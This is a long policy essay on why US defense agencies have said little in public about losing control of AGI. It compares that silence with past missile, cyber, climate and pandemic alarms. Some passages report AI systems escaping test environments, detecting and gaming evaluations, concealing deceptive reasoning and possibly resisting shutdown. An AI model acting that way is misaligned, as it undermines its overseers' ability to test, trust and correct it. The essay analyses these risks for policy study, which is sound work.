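General Dynamics could not have sold many Atlas missiles without the government, but AI companies do not need the Pentagon in this way. If all four companies that received contracts in July 2025 got the same $200 million maximum as Anthropic over two years, they would receive a combined $400 million a year, about a thousandth of the private spending on AI infrastructure that Stanley cited for 2025. The Pentagon also buys AI in other ways, but even if it spent twenty times as much, the total would be only 2 percent of that private spending.

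Unlike the contractors in the iron triangle, an AI company whose money comes from investors and ordinary businesses gains little from a frightened Pentagon. It can also afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The ban on doing business with defense contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. Its lawyers presented evidence that cancellations could cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

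The Pentagon has little to gain by demanding that someone build AGI, because private companies are already paying for it. But that doesn't explain why the Pentagon hasn't asked for money to defend against AGI. In NSPM-11, Trump called for secure computing centers and a range for testing military AI, both "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress still has to fund them, and it might provide more money if it were frightened.

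### Warnings from the companies and their staff

The loudest institutional warnings about AGI have come from the companies trying to build it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced in TIME, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that losing control of AI could result in human extinction.

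The most widely supported of these warnings is "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 28, 2026. Its first 1,224 signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories worried mainly about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

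OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so the warning came from the companies as well as from individuals. By then, senior defense and intelligence officials had said little in public about loss of control beyond Gabbard's one sentence.

A defense agency that joined in now would add little information and might seem to be taking Anthropic's side. In January Hegseth titled part of his AI strategy "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and in April he told senators that Anthropic's chief executive was "an ideological lunatic". Such remarks could discourage an ambitious official from raising the alarm. This can explain some of the silence in 2026, but not in earlier years, when the Pentagon and the companies were on better terms.

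### Whether the companies are exaggerating

Companies can exaggerate threats too. Calling a model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and expensive safety rules could hurt small competitors more than large ones.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, makes a related complaint in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026). Siskind compares AI executives to a Chicken Little who also manufactures the falling acorns. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as a lesson about what models can now do, but people at OpenAI had reduced the models' safety limits for the test, designed the closed environment and given the models a tool that could reach the internet. Siskind is mostly accusing AI executives of evading responsibility. Siskind also wants stronger federal oversight, which would make little sense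 if the danger were imaginary.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, come closer to alleging threat inflation. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations use a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to speed up military adoption and replace established safety standards with vague ones. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about one chance in 10,000 per year that a plant would kill any given person. Starr also thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Nobody has agreed on a similar limit for AI, so the companies both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

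The dispute with Anthropic complicates this argument, because the company insisted that its model was too unreliable for a military use, while the Pentagon pushed for fewer limits. But Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that Anthropic had already accepted many other military uses, including offensive cyber operations.

The companies' critics also ask why anyone who feared AGI would keep building it. The usual answer is that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Every company would rather that they all slowed down than that they all raced. But each does better by racing, whatever the others do, because a company that slows down alone loses its position and one that races alone wins. Only an agreement that someone can verify and enforce gets them out of it. That is why the letter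 appeals to Washington. It also considers international tools, because Chinese companies face the same choice.

This answer explains why a sincerely worried company might continue, but a company that privately thought the danger was small could give it too. It also covers only the speed of development, and companies can take other precautions alone, as OpenAI did not need an international agreement to keep its test environment off the internet.

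A company's warning is more convincing when giving it harms the company. OpenAI's disclosure was embarrassing, and Hugging Face had independently detected the break-in. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over its two restrictions. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" required less sacrifice, since it committed nobody to slowing down. But the letter's wording is much more cautious than the Air Force's missile estimates. According to the letter, AI companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

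### Government control as a prize

A warning might bring the Pentagon more than the money that the argument has assumed so far. If officials persuaded Congress that AGI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, Congress might let them take control of the companies. An agency that ran the development of AGI would have more power than any service gained from the missile gap, so private ownership could be a reason to raise the alarm.

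In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected the national security establishment to recognize the importance of AGI as the technology improved, and the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that a startup could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies and that no government would let a startup control such a powerful technology. The government would not have to nationalize the companies, which might work for it much as aircraft manufacturers do.

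In December 2026 the forecast still has time to come true. Read strictly, it requires the government to direct the training of the most advanced models, probably in secure facilities, and there is no public sign of that. In NSPM-11 Trump told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to consider developing their own only when commercial products don't suit their security needs or mission. Three days earlier he had set up a framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberspace. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explains that participation in the framework is voluntary, and so is the September accord. "Some form" of project is hard to test for, because on a loose reading the contracts for classified networks might already count as the beginning of one.

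The government has nevertheless taken considerable control. In mid-2026 Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. None of this required the Pentagon to warn the public about AGI. Even Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act rested on Claude's usefulness to the military, and he said nothing about it being dangerous. If officials can get much of what they want from the companies on narrower grounds, they have less reason to raise a broader alarm.

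Taking over the companies would also have disadvantages for the Pentagon. Michael thinks relying on a single model was a mistake, because the leading company can change every month, and one government project might recreate that dependence. Many of the researchers might not join a government project. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If the Pentagon ran the project, it would also take the blame if a system escaped. Executives like the ones Wilson described would probably prefer to remain the companies' customers.

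Aschenbrenner expected growing alarm about AGI to draw the government in. The government has become much more involved since 2024, but mostly because officials want to use the models, keep them from rivals and limit their use in hacking.

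## Which AI dangers fit a military mission

The government's main reasons for getting involved in AI resemble work that defense and intelligence agencies already do. The last of the four proposed explanations for the agencies' silence is that AGI's dangers fit no organization's core mission, but that can't be true of every danger. AGI might give an enemy a better cyberweapon, help a terrorist make a pathogen, or stop obeying its operators, and the armed forces are much better prepared for some of these than for others. If the explanation is right, officials should talk mostly about the dangers that fit their agencies' missions.

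### RAND's five problems

In March 2025, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that AGI could cause five kinds of trouble:

- One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace.
- AGI might change what wins wars, for example by altering whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them. Mitre calls this a systemic shift.
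- AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches nonexperts to make dangerous weapons.
- An AGI might become an "artificial entity" that acts on its own and, in the extreme case, resists shutdown.
- The race to build AGI might make war more likely, because countries may act on what they fear a rival is about to achieve.

Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee, introduced the forerunner of Section 1535 four months later. Mitre suggested that senators use the list to judge the next National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon was starting to write. The published strategy mentions AI only once, and that mention is unrelated to any of the five items on the list.

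Mitre did not say who should deal with each problem. That depends on whether there is an adversary, which mission the danger fits, what the remedy is and who pays for it. Loss of control has two rows here because its active and passive forms would burden different people.

| Danger | Adversary | Mission it fits | Remedy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A rival state, usually China | Deterrence, cyber defense, intelligence | Get the weapon first, or protect networks and nuclear forces against it | Taxpayers, while existing programs gain |
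| Systemic shifts | Rival armed forces | Every service's preparation for war | Adopt AI faster and change the mix of weapons | Taxpayers, and the branches whose weapons lose value |
| Empowered nonexperts | Terrorists and criminals, often unknown in advance | Counterterrorism and biological defense, shared with civilian agencies | Limits on what models will explain, disease surveillance, vaccines | AI companies and taxpayers |
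| Instability | A rival state, whose fear is part of the danger | Deterrence, though reassurance is mostly diplomats' work | Protected AI facilities, threats of retaliation, openness, agreements | Taxpayers, and military programs that an agreement would limit |
| Active loss of control | None | Partly cyber defense | Testing, isolation, means of shutdown, delay | AI companies and the Pentagon's own AI programs |
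| Passive loss of control | None | None | Slower decisions, with people in charge of them | Commanders who want speed |

Some of these entries are judgment calls, and knowing what officials had said by late 2026 could bias them. But Mitre chose the dangers before officials made most of those statements, and for a different purpose.

Wonder weapons suit the armed forces best. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that if an enemy's AI could reliably find missile submarines, a country might doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Navy, which runs the American submarines, could respond with quieter boats or better decoys, which it would probably want anyway. But the danger may be smaller than it sounds. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that no country could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. The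 defender could also use decoys, vary its behavior at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. An accurate warning would include these doubts, but a service that wanted new submarines would have little reason to emphasize them.

On systemic shifts, Mitre argues that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, told ChinaTalk that American companies might lead in AI while bureaucracy, budget rules and relations with Congress hold the government back. That worry suits the CDAO, whose job is to promote AI adoption, better than it suits some officers, because moving from a few expensive, precise weapons to masses of cheap ones would make the people who operate the expensive ones less important.

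The armed forces are less well placed to stop nonexperts from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. The attacker may be one person inside the United States, where the military has little authority. Mitre notes that building such a weapon takes more than knowing how, although AI agents may help with some of the practical steps. Companies decide what information their models provide, and civilian health agencies would detect an outbreak, so a Pentagon warning would mostly create work for them.

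It is harder to say whether instability fits a military mission. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, describes three ways to prevent an attack on a country's AGI program: protect it, threaten retaliation or reassure the rival. The Pentagon has people and budgets for protection and threats, though threats work poorly against sabotage if the victim can't tell who did it. Reassurance might mean opening programs to outsiders or sharing technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" with common standards, such as distinct hardware, that would let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. Few officers would campaign for this, because the Pentagon would have to make its own military AI easier for China to identify.

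### Why loss of control fits worst

Mueller's strategies all aim to persuade a rival not to attack. There may be nobody to persuade if an AI system has escaped human control. Defending networks would still help, but such a system has no capital city to threaten and no government to negotiate with.

AI systems can also be dangerous without enemy interference. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, separates AI systems that an adversary has tampered with from misaligned ones, which pursue something other than what their makers intended. Misalignment can arise in ordinary training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned a goal that happened to match the intended one until conditions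 changed, as they constantly do in war.

More capability usually helps an unreliable system, but it can make a misaligned one worse. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, an upgrade may only make it better at finding them.

According to CNAS, many of the same tools can detect tampering and misalignment. An agency could ask for money to protect AI from Chinese sabotage and get some protection against misalignment as well. That may be the easiest way to fund work on misalignment, but the agency's public warnings would then be about China.

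Testing systems before using them is only a partial remedy, because engineers can't predict what a large neural network will do by reading its code, and some models can pass a test partly because they recognize it. In certain alignment tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

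Buying AI models the way the Pentagon buys other equipment could even make matters worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If the Pentagon rejected every model with suspicious reasoning, developers would have an incentive to train models to hide such reasoning.

Suppose a program manager has promised commanders an AI planning tool by October, and tests in August suggest that it sometimes ignores its limits. The manager can delay the tool, restrict what it can access, or deliver it anyway. A delay would break the promise, and restrictions would make the tool less useful. If either precaution prevented an accident, nobody would know. This case falls under "little response" in Friedman's scheme.

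No department would naturally lead on AGI, either. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, RAND has players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the heads of several departments. Decisions about AGI may well belong there, but the committee has no programs of its own to defend.

The armed forces have experience with weapons that fail or hit their own side. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS says incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, so loss of control might fit the old task of making sure that weapons work. CNAS also expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what the military can do with AI, because commanders gain most from a powerful system when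 they can safely connect it to real forces and networks. Programs would then need alignment to grow. This is probably the best objection to the idea that loss of control fits no mission. But with the Patriot, the investment in testing came after people had died, and the need for reliable systems gives engineers a reason to fix problems quietly while giving officials hardly any reason to frighten the public.

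### Alarm about China's AI

Officials who want to warn about AI can choose a danger that involves an enemy. In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer, told Fox News that China's AI and other technology were "an existential threat to our kids" (*Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*). He meant losing to China, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI use "existential" to mean human extinction. He also complained that the Pentagon gave technology too low a priority.

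Companies had already used the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defense companies then used the same fear to promote military AI.

The most important official document is the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a six-page memo from Hegseth issued on January 9. In it, he writes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, and elsewhere in the memo he uses the word only in its bureaucratic sense, to mean that policies agree with one another. But CNAS reads the sentence as a reference to AI alignment, and it would make little sense otherwise.

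Hegseth's orders give the judgment practical force:

- The CDAO must set measures of deployment speed for seven leading projects and report on them every month.
- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in law.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

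Hegseth also names "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed. Under the memo, a program manager who gets a troubling test result in August is still rewarded for delivering in October. Hegseth orders a benchmark for models' "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological bias, but none for whether operators can keep control of a model. Since the board can't waive laws, Section 1535 and the assessment framework that Congress ordered remain in force.

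The memo is weaker evidence of alarm about China than it first appears. Hegseth calls military AI a race five times but never names China or mentions AGI. He says the United States is ahead and has combat data that no other military can match. The Air Force argued in 1960 that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, while Hegseth argues that the United States must keep racing to stay ahead.

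The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did make AGI itself the object of the race. MeriTalk reported that the commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and it wanted the Pentagon to help give the project priority. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about the plan and found that both parties were broadly eager to outcompete China, while neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

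The commission gave weak evidence for its proposal. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, its report called the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead varying from one technology to another. That claim is about emerging technologies in general, so it is little evidence of who is closer to AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* finds that the targets for 2030 that China's government set in 2017 were only slightly more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts, which put China's AI market at $155 billion in 2030 and America's at $224 billion. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have aimed higher. But the targets were seven years old when the commission reported, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

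Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Hegseth on March 3, 2026, about what the AI Futures Steering Committee should study. The letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), lists six topics, all concerning China or competition with it. Banks asks how large the gap in AI capability is, whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centers, and how China might sabotage American AI. He leaves out the committee's duty to study how people could override AI systems.

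Banks also asks whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress suddenly accelerates. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" feared losing control of this process, but Banks wants to know whether it could give one country a lasting lead. He also asks how Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones. Loss of control otherwise has no foreign culprit, but an official could easily turn this last question into a warning that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI.

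Officials who mention a rival can expect more support. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, conducted in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. In the survey, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, and the share who strongly supported it roughly doubled, to 25 percent. The headline names China, but the result as Axios describes it concerns "another country", so it doesn't show how naming China would affect support. The result resembles Kaufmann's account of Iraq, in which the majority view also changed when the question did.

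This shows that many people in Washington see advanced AI as a contest with China. It's much less clear that defense agencies themselves raised an alarm about Chinese AGI. The commission and Banks are on Congress's side of government, and Chaillan had already resigned. Stanley and Adams warned about Chinese AI while still in office, but neither warning was about AGI. The commission had offered the Pentagon a part in what might have become one of the largest research programs in American history, but Stanley still preferred to rely on private investment.

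### Shanahan's warning of a new "bomber gap"

Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's early AI programs, has warned of a mistaken "bomber gap" over AI, in which Americans would again race to catch up with a rival that was not ahead. His warning is more credible because he had professional reasons to want more money for those programs.

In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), Shanahan later told senators that exaggerated claims about AI and confusion about other countries' progress were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion". Each side might then rush untested systems into service because it believed the other was doing so. He rejected the idea that the United States had "lost" the AI race, because in his experience the Chinese military had similar trouble using AI on a large scale.

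But Shanahan also wrote that the United States could not afford to slow down, that avoiding risk led to "irrelevance", and that the Pentagon should increase AI funding substantially. So someone can reject claims of an AI gap and still want more AI funding. Shanahan differs from Hegseth mainly on testing, which Shanahan considers compatible with speed and at least as important for AI as for any other military equipment. He also asked for regularly updated comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian AI, which intelligence agencies would have to produce. These comparisons would make it harder to claim a gap that does not exist.

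Shanahan has kept to this position. He questioned the "AI arms race" narrative in CNAS's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025), and in 2026 he discussed unofficial meetings between American and Chinese AI specialists in DefenseScoop's *Jack Shanahan*.

RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) also describes this pattern, comparing worries about Chinese AI, hypersonic missiles and microchips to the fear in the film *Dr. Strangelove* of falling behind even in mine shafts.

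### Whether concern about China is accurate

Alarm about Chinese AI may resemble old mistakes, but under Friedman's definition it is threat inflation only if it exaggerates the danger, and on the quality of Chinese models it mostly does not. The Cipher Brief gives estimates from 2026 that the best Chinese models are three to six months behind American ones, and one of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. That summer Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, called new Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 "very impressive" in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* claimed in May 2026 that Chinese developers had closed the gap, which the estimates do not support. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, a cybersecurity company, told The Cipher Brief that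 China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

Banks writes in his letter that in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek "caught much of our national security community by surprise". This is good evidence against systematic exaggeration, because people who had been overestimating Chinese AI would not have been surprised to find it so good.

Good models are less certain to give China a military advantage. A lead of a few months matters little to armed forces that take years to absorb new technology. Suppose an American company develops a capability seven months before a Chinese one, but the American military needs 24 months to field it and the Chinese military needs 15. China would field it in month 22, two months before the United States. If both militaries needed 24 months, the United States would keep its seven-month lead. Hegseth's 30-day rule is a sensible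 response to this problem, although delivering a model is only the first step in learning to fight with it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, disputes the assumption that China will win on adoption if its models are nearly as good. Shanahan's testimony also gives reason to doubt that assumption.

The most speculative claim is that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies this belief as part of the reasoning behind the race. American export controls on AI chips grew partly out of related ideas about restricting computing power. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons counts against the most extreme version of the claim, and Banks asks whether a lasting lead is possible rather than assuming it is.

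One of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation is assuming the worst on several separate questions. Suppose the chance that China stays within a year of the United States is 90 percent, the chance that its military then adopts AI faster is 50 percent, and the chance that this produces a lasting advantage is 30 percent. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14 percent. Someone who presents the sound evidence on Chinese models as proof of all three exaggerates the danger.

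Speed may also increase the other dangers on RAND's list. Mitre made a similar point in June 2025 to SMA, a Pentagon program that brings in outside experts. According to its *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he thought progress on one of the five problems could undermine progress on others. Faster deployment might protect the United States against a Chinese wonder weapon while making a loss of control more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer, because the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. But she means a race in which countries can see one another's progress, and Hegseth's strategy has classified annexes.

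A one-in-seven chance of a lasting Chinese advantage would still justify a great deal of effort, as would a similar chance of losing control of AI. In his memo, Hegseth ranks the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of misalignment without estimating either.

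## Comparison with cyber threats, climate change and pandemics

Anyone can make four barriers fit a single case of silence. Applying them to other threats, including some that the Pentagon has warned about loudly, is a harder test. In the table below, a barrier scores 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if fully present. For climate change and pandemics, "private technology" means that private companies control much of the cause or the remedy. If the barriers explain the silence, threats with higher totals should draw less alarm from defense institutions.

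| Threat | No owner | No budget line | Private technology | Poor mission fit | Total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles, 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loud |
| Cyberattack, 2012 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Loud |
| Weak encryption found by AI, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Moderate |
| Cyberattack, late 1990s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Moderate |
| Pandemics, before 2020 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Quiet |
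| Climate change | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Loud or absent, depending on the president |
| Loss of control of AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Almost none |

The totals roughly fit the explanations. Defense institutions warned the public about all three threats at the top of the table and have said least about the one at the bottom. The fit is weaker in the middle. Cyberattack in the late 1990s and pandemics both score 5, but officials talked about them very differently, and the alarm about climate change rose and fell while its score stayed the same.

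These scores are judgments made with hindsight, and a critic could fairly move several of them by a point, which would reorder the middle rows. The table also has fewer separate cases than rows, because cyberattack appears twice and weak encryption is closely related to it. The barriers are not independent either. The scores for owner and budget line are identical in five of the seven rows and never differ by more than one, since an organization that takes on a threat usually gets money for it and then comes to see it as part of its mission. The private technology column is the least useful, because five threats score 2 on it and the alarm about them ranges from loud to almost none.

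### How cyber threats found an owner

Cyber threats are the hardest case for the theory, because when the warnings began, private companies ran most of the internet and no military service was in charge of dealing with the problem. In June 1997 an NSA team used ordinary hacking tools to break into Pentagon computers in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre soon warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". At the time nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for defending all its networks, and the task force it set up to do this in 1998 was tiny.

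Warnings about cyber threats came before any one organization was responsible for dealing with them. But several organizations could imagine taking on that role, and the Air Force tried hardest to get it. In 2005 its leaders added cyberspace to its official mission, and they then planned their own Cyber Command. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, point out that the Air Force had been shrinking and that the military saw cyberspace as a new area for spending. By 2008, communities in 18 states were competing for the headquarters, which supporters expected to bring at least 10,000 jobs. Bossier City, Louisiana, started building an $11 million bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat.

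The Air Force did not win control of Cyber Command. Defense Secretary Robert Gates created today's command, which serves all the armed forces, and put it beside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. The state's governor predicted more than 21,000 jobs. Brito and Watkins write that the Air Force established Cyber Command in 2010, but they confuse two organizations. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in 2018. The Pentagon asked for about $3.2 billion for cybersecurity in fiscal 2012 and about $14.5 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2025. The figures don't cover exactly the same things, but the growth is far too large for changes in definitions to plausibly explain.

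Poor mission fit was the weakest of the four barriers for cyber from the beginning. The worst intruders were foreign states, and the NSA had spent decades breaking into foreign communications and protecting American ones. The late 1990s still score 1, because most officers regarded computer networks as support for fighting rather than part of it. The lack of an owner and the lack of a budget line stopped being barriers between about 2005 and 2010. The internet remained privately owned, but the Pentagon didn't need to control private networks to request money for defending its own and attacking those of other countries.

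The cyber case therefore suggests that an agency does not have to be responsible for a threat before warning about it, and that wanting the responsibility may be enough. AI models demonstrated loss of control in summer 2026 when they escaped their test environments, but no service has sought responsibility for that problem as the Air Force did for cyberspace. This could still change, since 13 years passed between Eligible Receiver and the opening of Cyber Command.

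Leon Panetta's warnings don't fit even this looser version of the theory very well. In February 2011, as director of the CIA, he told Congress that the next Pearl Harbor could be a cyberattack, although defending the country's networks was not the CIA's job. He repeated the warning many times after moving to the Pentagon, according to *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (Garamone, 2012). He seems to have believed it whichever agency he was running.

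The best-known warning of this kind is Defense Secretary Leon Panetta's speech to business executives in New York on October 11, 2012, published as *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012). He said that a cyberattack by a state or an extremist group could be as destructive as the attacks of September 11 and could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor", as Security Magazine reported. In a passage reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Panetta on cyber threats to the US*, he also called the present "a pre-9/11 moment" and asked Congress and the executives for help. A major cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate two months earlier. No defense secretary has given a comparable speech about AGI.

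### Whether the cyber alarm was exaggerated

Brito and Watkins thought officials had exaggerated the cyber threat, and compared their warnings with the case for invading Iraq. They accepted that criminals and hostile states threatened American networks, but objected that officials warned of something close to national ruin without giving evidence that the public could check.

One example was the number of times outsiders "probed" government computers. An influential commission put it at hundreds of thousands a day for the Pentagon, while a Pentagon official said 360 million, roughly a thousand times as many. Neither figure is very informative, because a probe is like trying a doorknob and need not lead to a break-in.

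Brito and Watkins most harshly criticized *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. *Cyber War* describes a 15-minute attack that causes refinery fires, train derailments and a national blackout, and kills several thousand Americans. But most of the evidence that readers could check concerned attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Clarke and Knake also linked the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a computer worm, although an official investigation had ruled that out. They linked a 2007 blackout in Brazil to hackers, although investigators there had blamed soot on the insulators. They explained the lack of better evidence by suggesting that Russia was saving its best weapons for a real war, an argument similar to one the Air Force had once used to defend its missile estimates.

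Many of the people giving these warnings stood to gain from them. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the government's largest technology contractors, when he wrote in The Washington Post that the country was losing a cyber war. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other weapons makers had recently opened cybersecurity divisions. Brito and Watkins called this a possible "cyber-industrial complex". But McConnell had also spent years seeing intelligence that his critics had not.

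Other critics thought the danger was real and the government too slow. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), rejected Brito and Watkins's conclusions. Husick and Turzanski's *Why “Cyber Pearl Harbor” Won’t Be Like Pearl Harbor At All* (2012) called Panetta's warning "embarrassingly late", but also unrealistic and unimaginative. Officials can evidently neglect a threat for years and then exaggerate one version of it when they do warn the public.

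Later events support both sides. Brito and Watkins dismissed as speculation the claim that China had planted hidden software in American infrastructure. But in February 2024 the NSA and other agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport companies and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. So far, though, nothing like the 15-minute attack or the cyber Pearl Harbor that officials warned of has happened. Cyber is therefore a reasonably good example of officials exaggerating a real threat, which is what many people would expect an AGI alarm to look like.

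### Climate change and the change of presidents

Climate change is a closer match for loss of control. There is no enemy to deter, civilians produce most of the emissions, and serious limits on emissions would burden industries that have strong reasons to resist. In 2007, eleven retired generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier" in a report for CNA, a research organization. In 2010, the Pentagon's main strategic review described it as "an accelerant of instability or conflict". Both phrases link climate change to wars and disasters that the armed forces already prepare for. Intelligence officials similarly describe AI mainly as a tool that makes existing enemies stronger.

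The Pentagon's statements on climate change then depended on who was president. The Trump administration left climate change out of its list of threats in the 2017 National Security Strategy, and the public summary of the Pentagon's strategy, released a month later, did not mention it either. But Congress called climate change a direct threat to national security in the defense policy act for fiscal 2018 and ordered a report on endangered bases. The Pentagon reported in January 2019 that 53 of the 79 bases it had examined already suffered from recurrent flooding, but it left out the ranking of the most vulnerable bases that Congress had requested. Lawmakers have likewise received partial answers about AGI, another threat that no agency is responsible for.

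After President Biden took office, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told a summit of world leaders in April 2021 that few threats "truly deserve to be called existential" and that the climate crisis was one of them. No sitting defense secretary has used language that strong about losing control of AI. For fiscal 2023, Austin's department requested $3.1 billion for climate programs, or 0.4 percent of its $773 billion request. Most of that was for making bases sturdier, which their commanders might have wanted anyway. In March 2025, Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap".

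The barriers therefore did not prevent a loud alarm about climate change when the president wanted one, but they may explain why it was so easy to stop. Cyber Command kept growing under presidents of both parties because thousands of people had careers in it, while climate change had a few offices and some construction money. If a future president worried about losing control of AI, the Pentagon would probably start talking about it within months, however it was organized. But if no office was responsible for the issue, the warnings might not survive the next election. Political leadership is therefore a more serious rival explanation to the four barriers than it first appeared.

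### Pandemics and the civilian owner

In the American government, a civilian agency is responsible for pandemics. In early 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an Army post in New Jersey. Although the outbreak was among soldiers, the head of the Centers for Disease Control proposed vaccinating the whole country. President Ford agreed, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the program because of a rare side effect. The pandemic never came. Evidently a health agency can raise an alarm about a threat in its own field as readily as an air force can.

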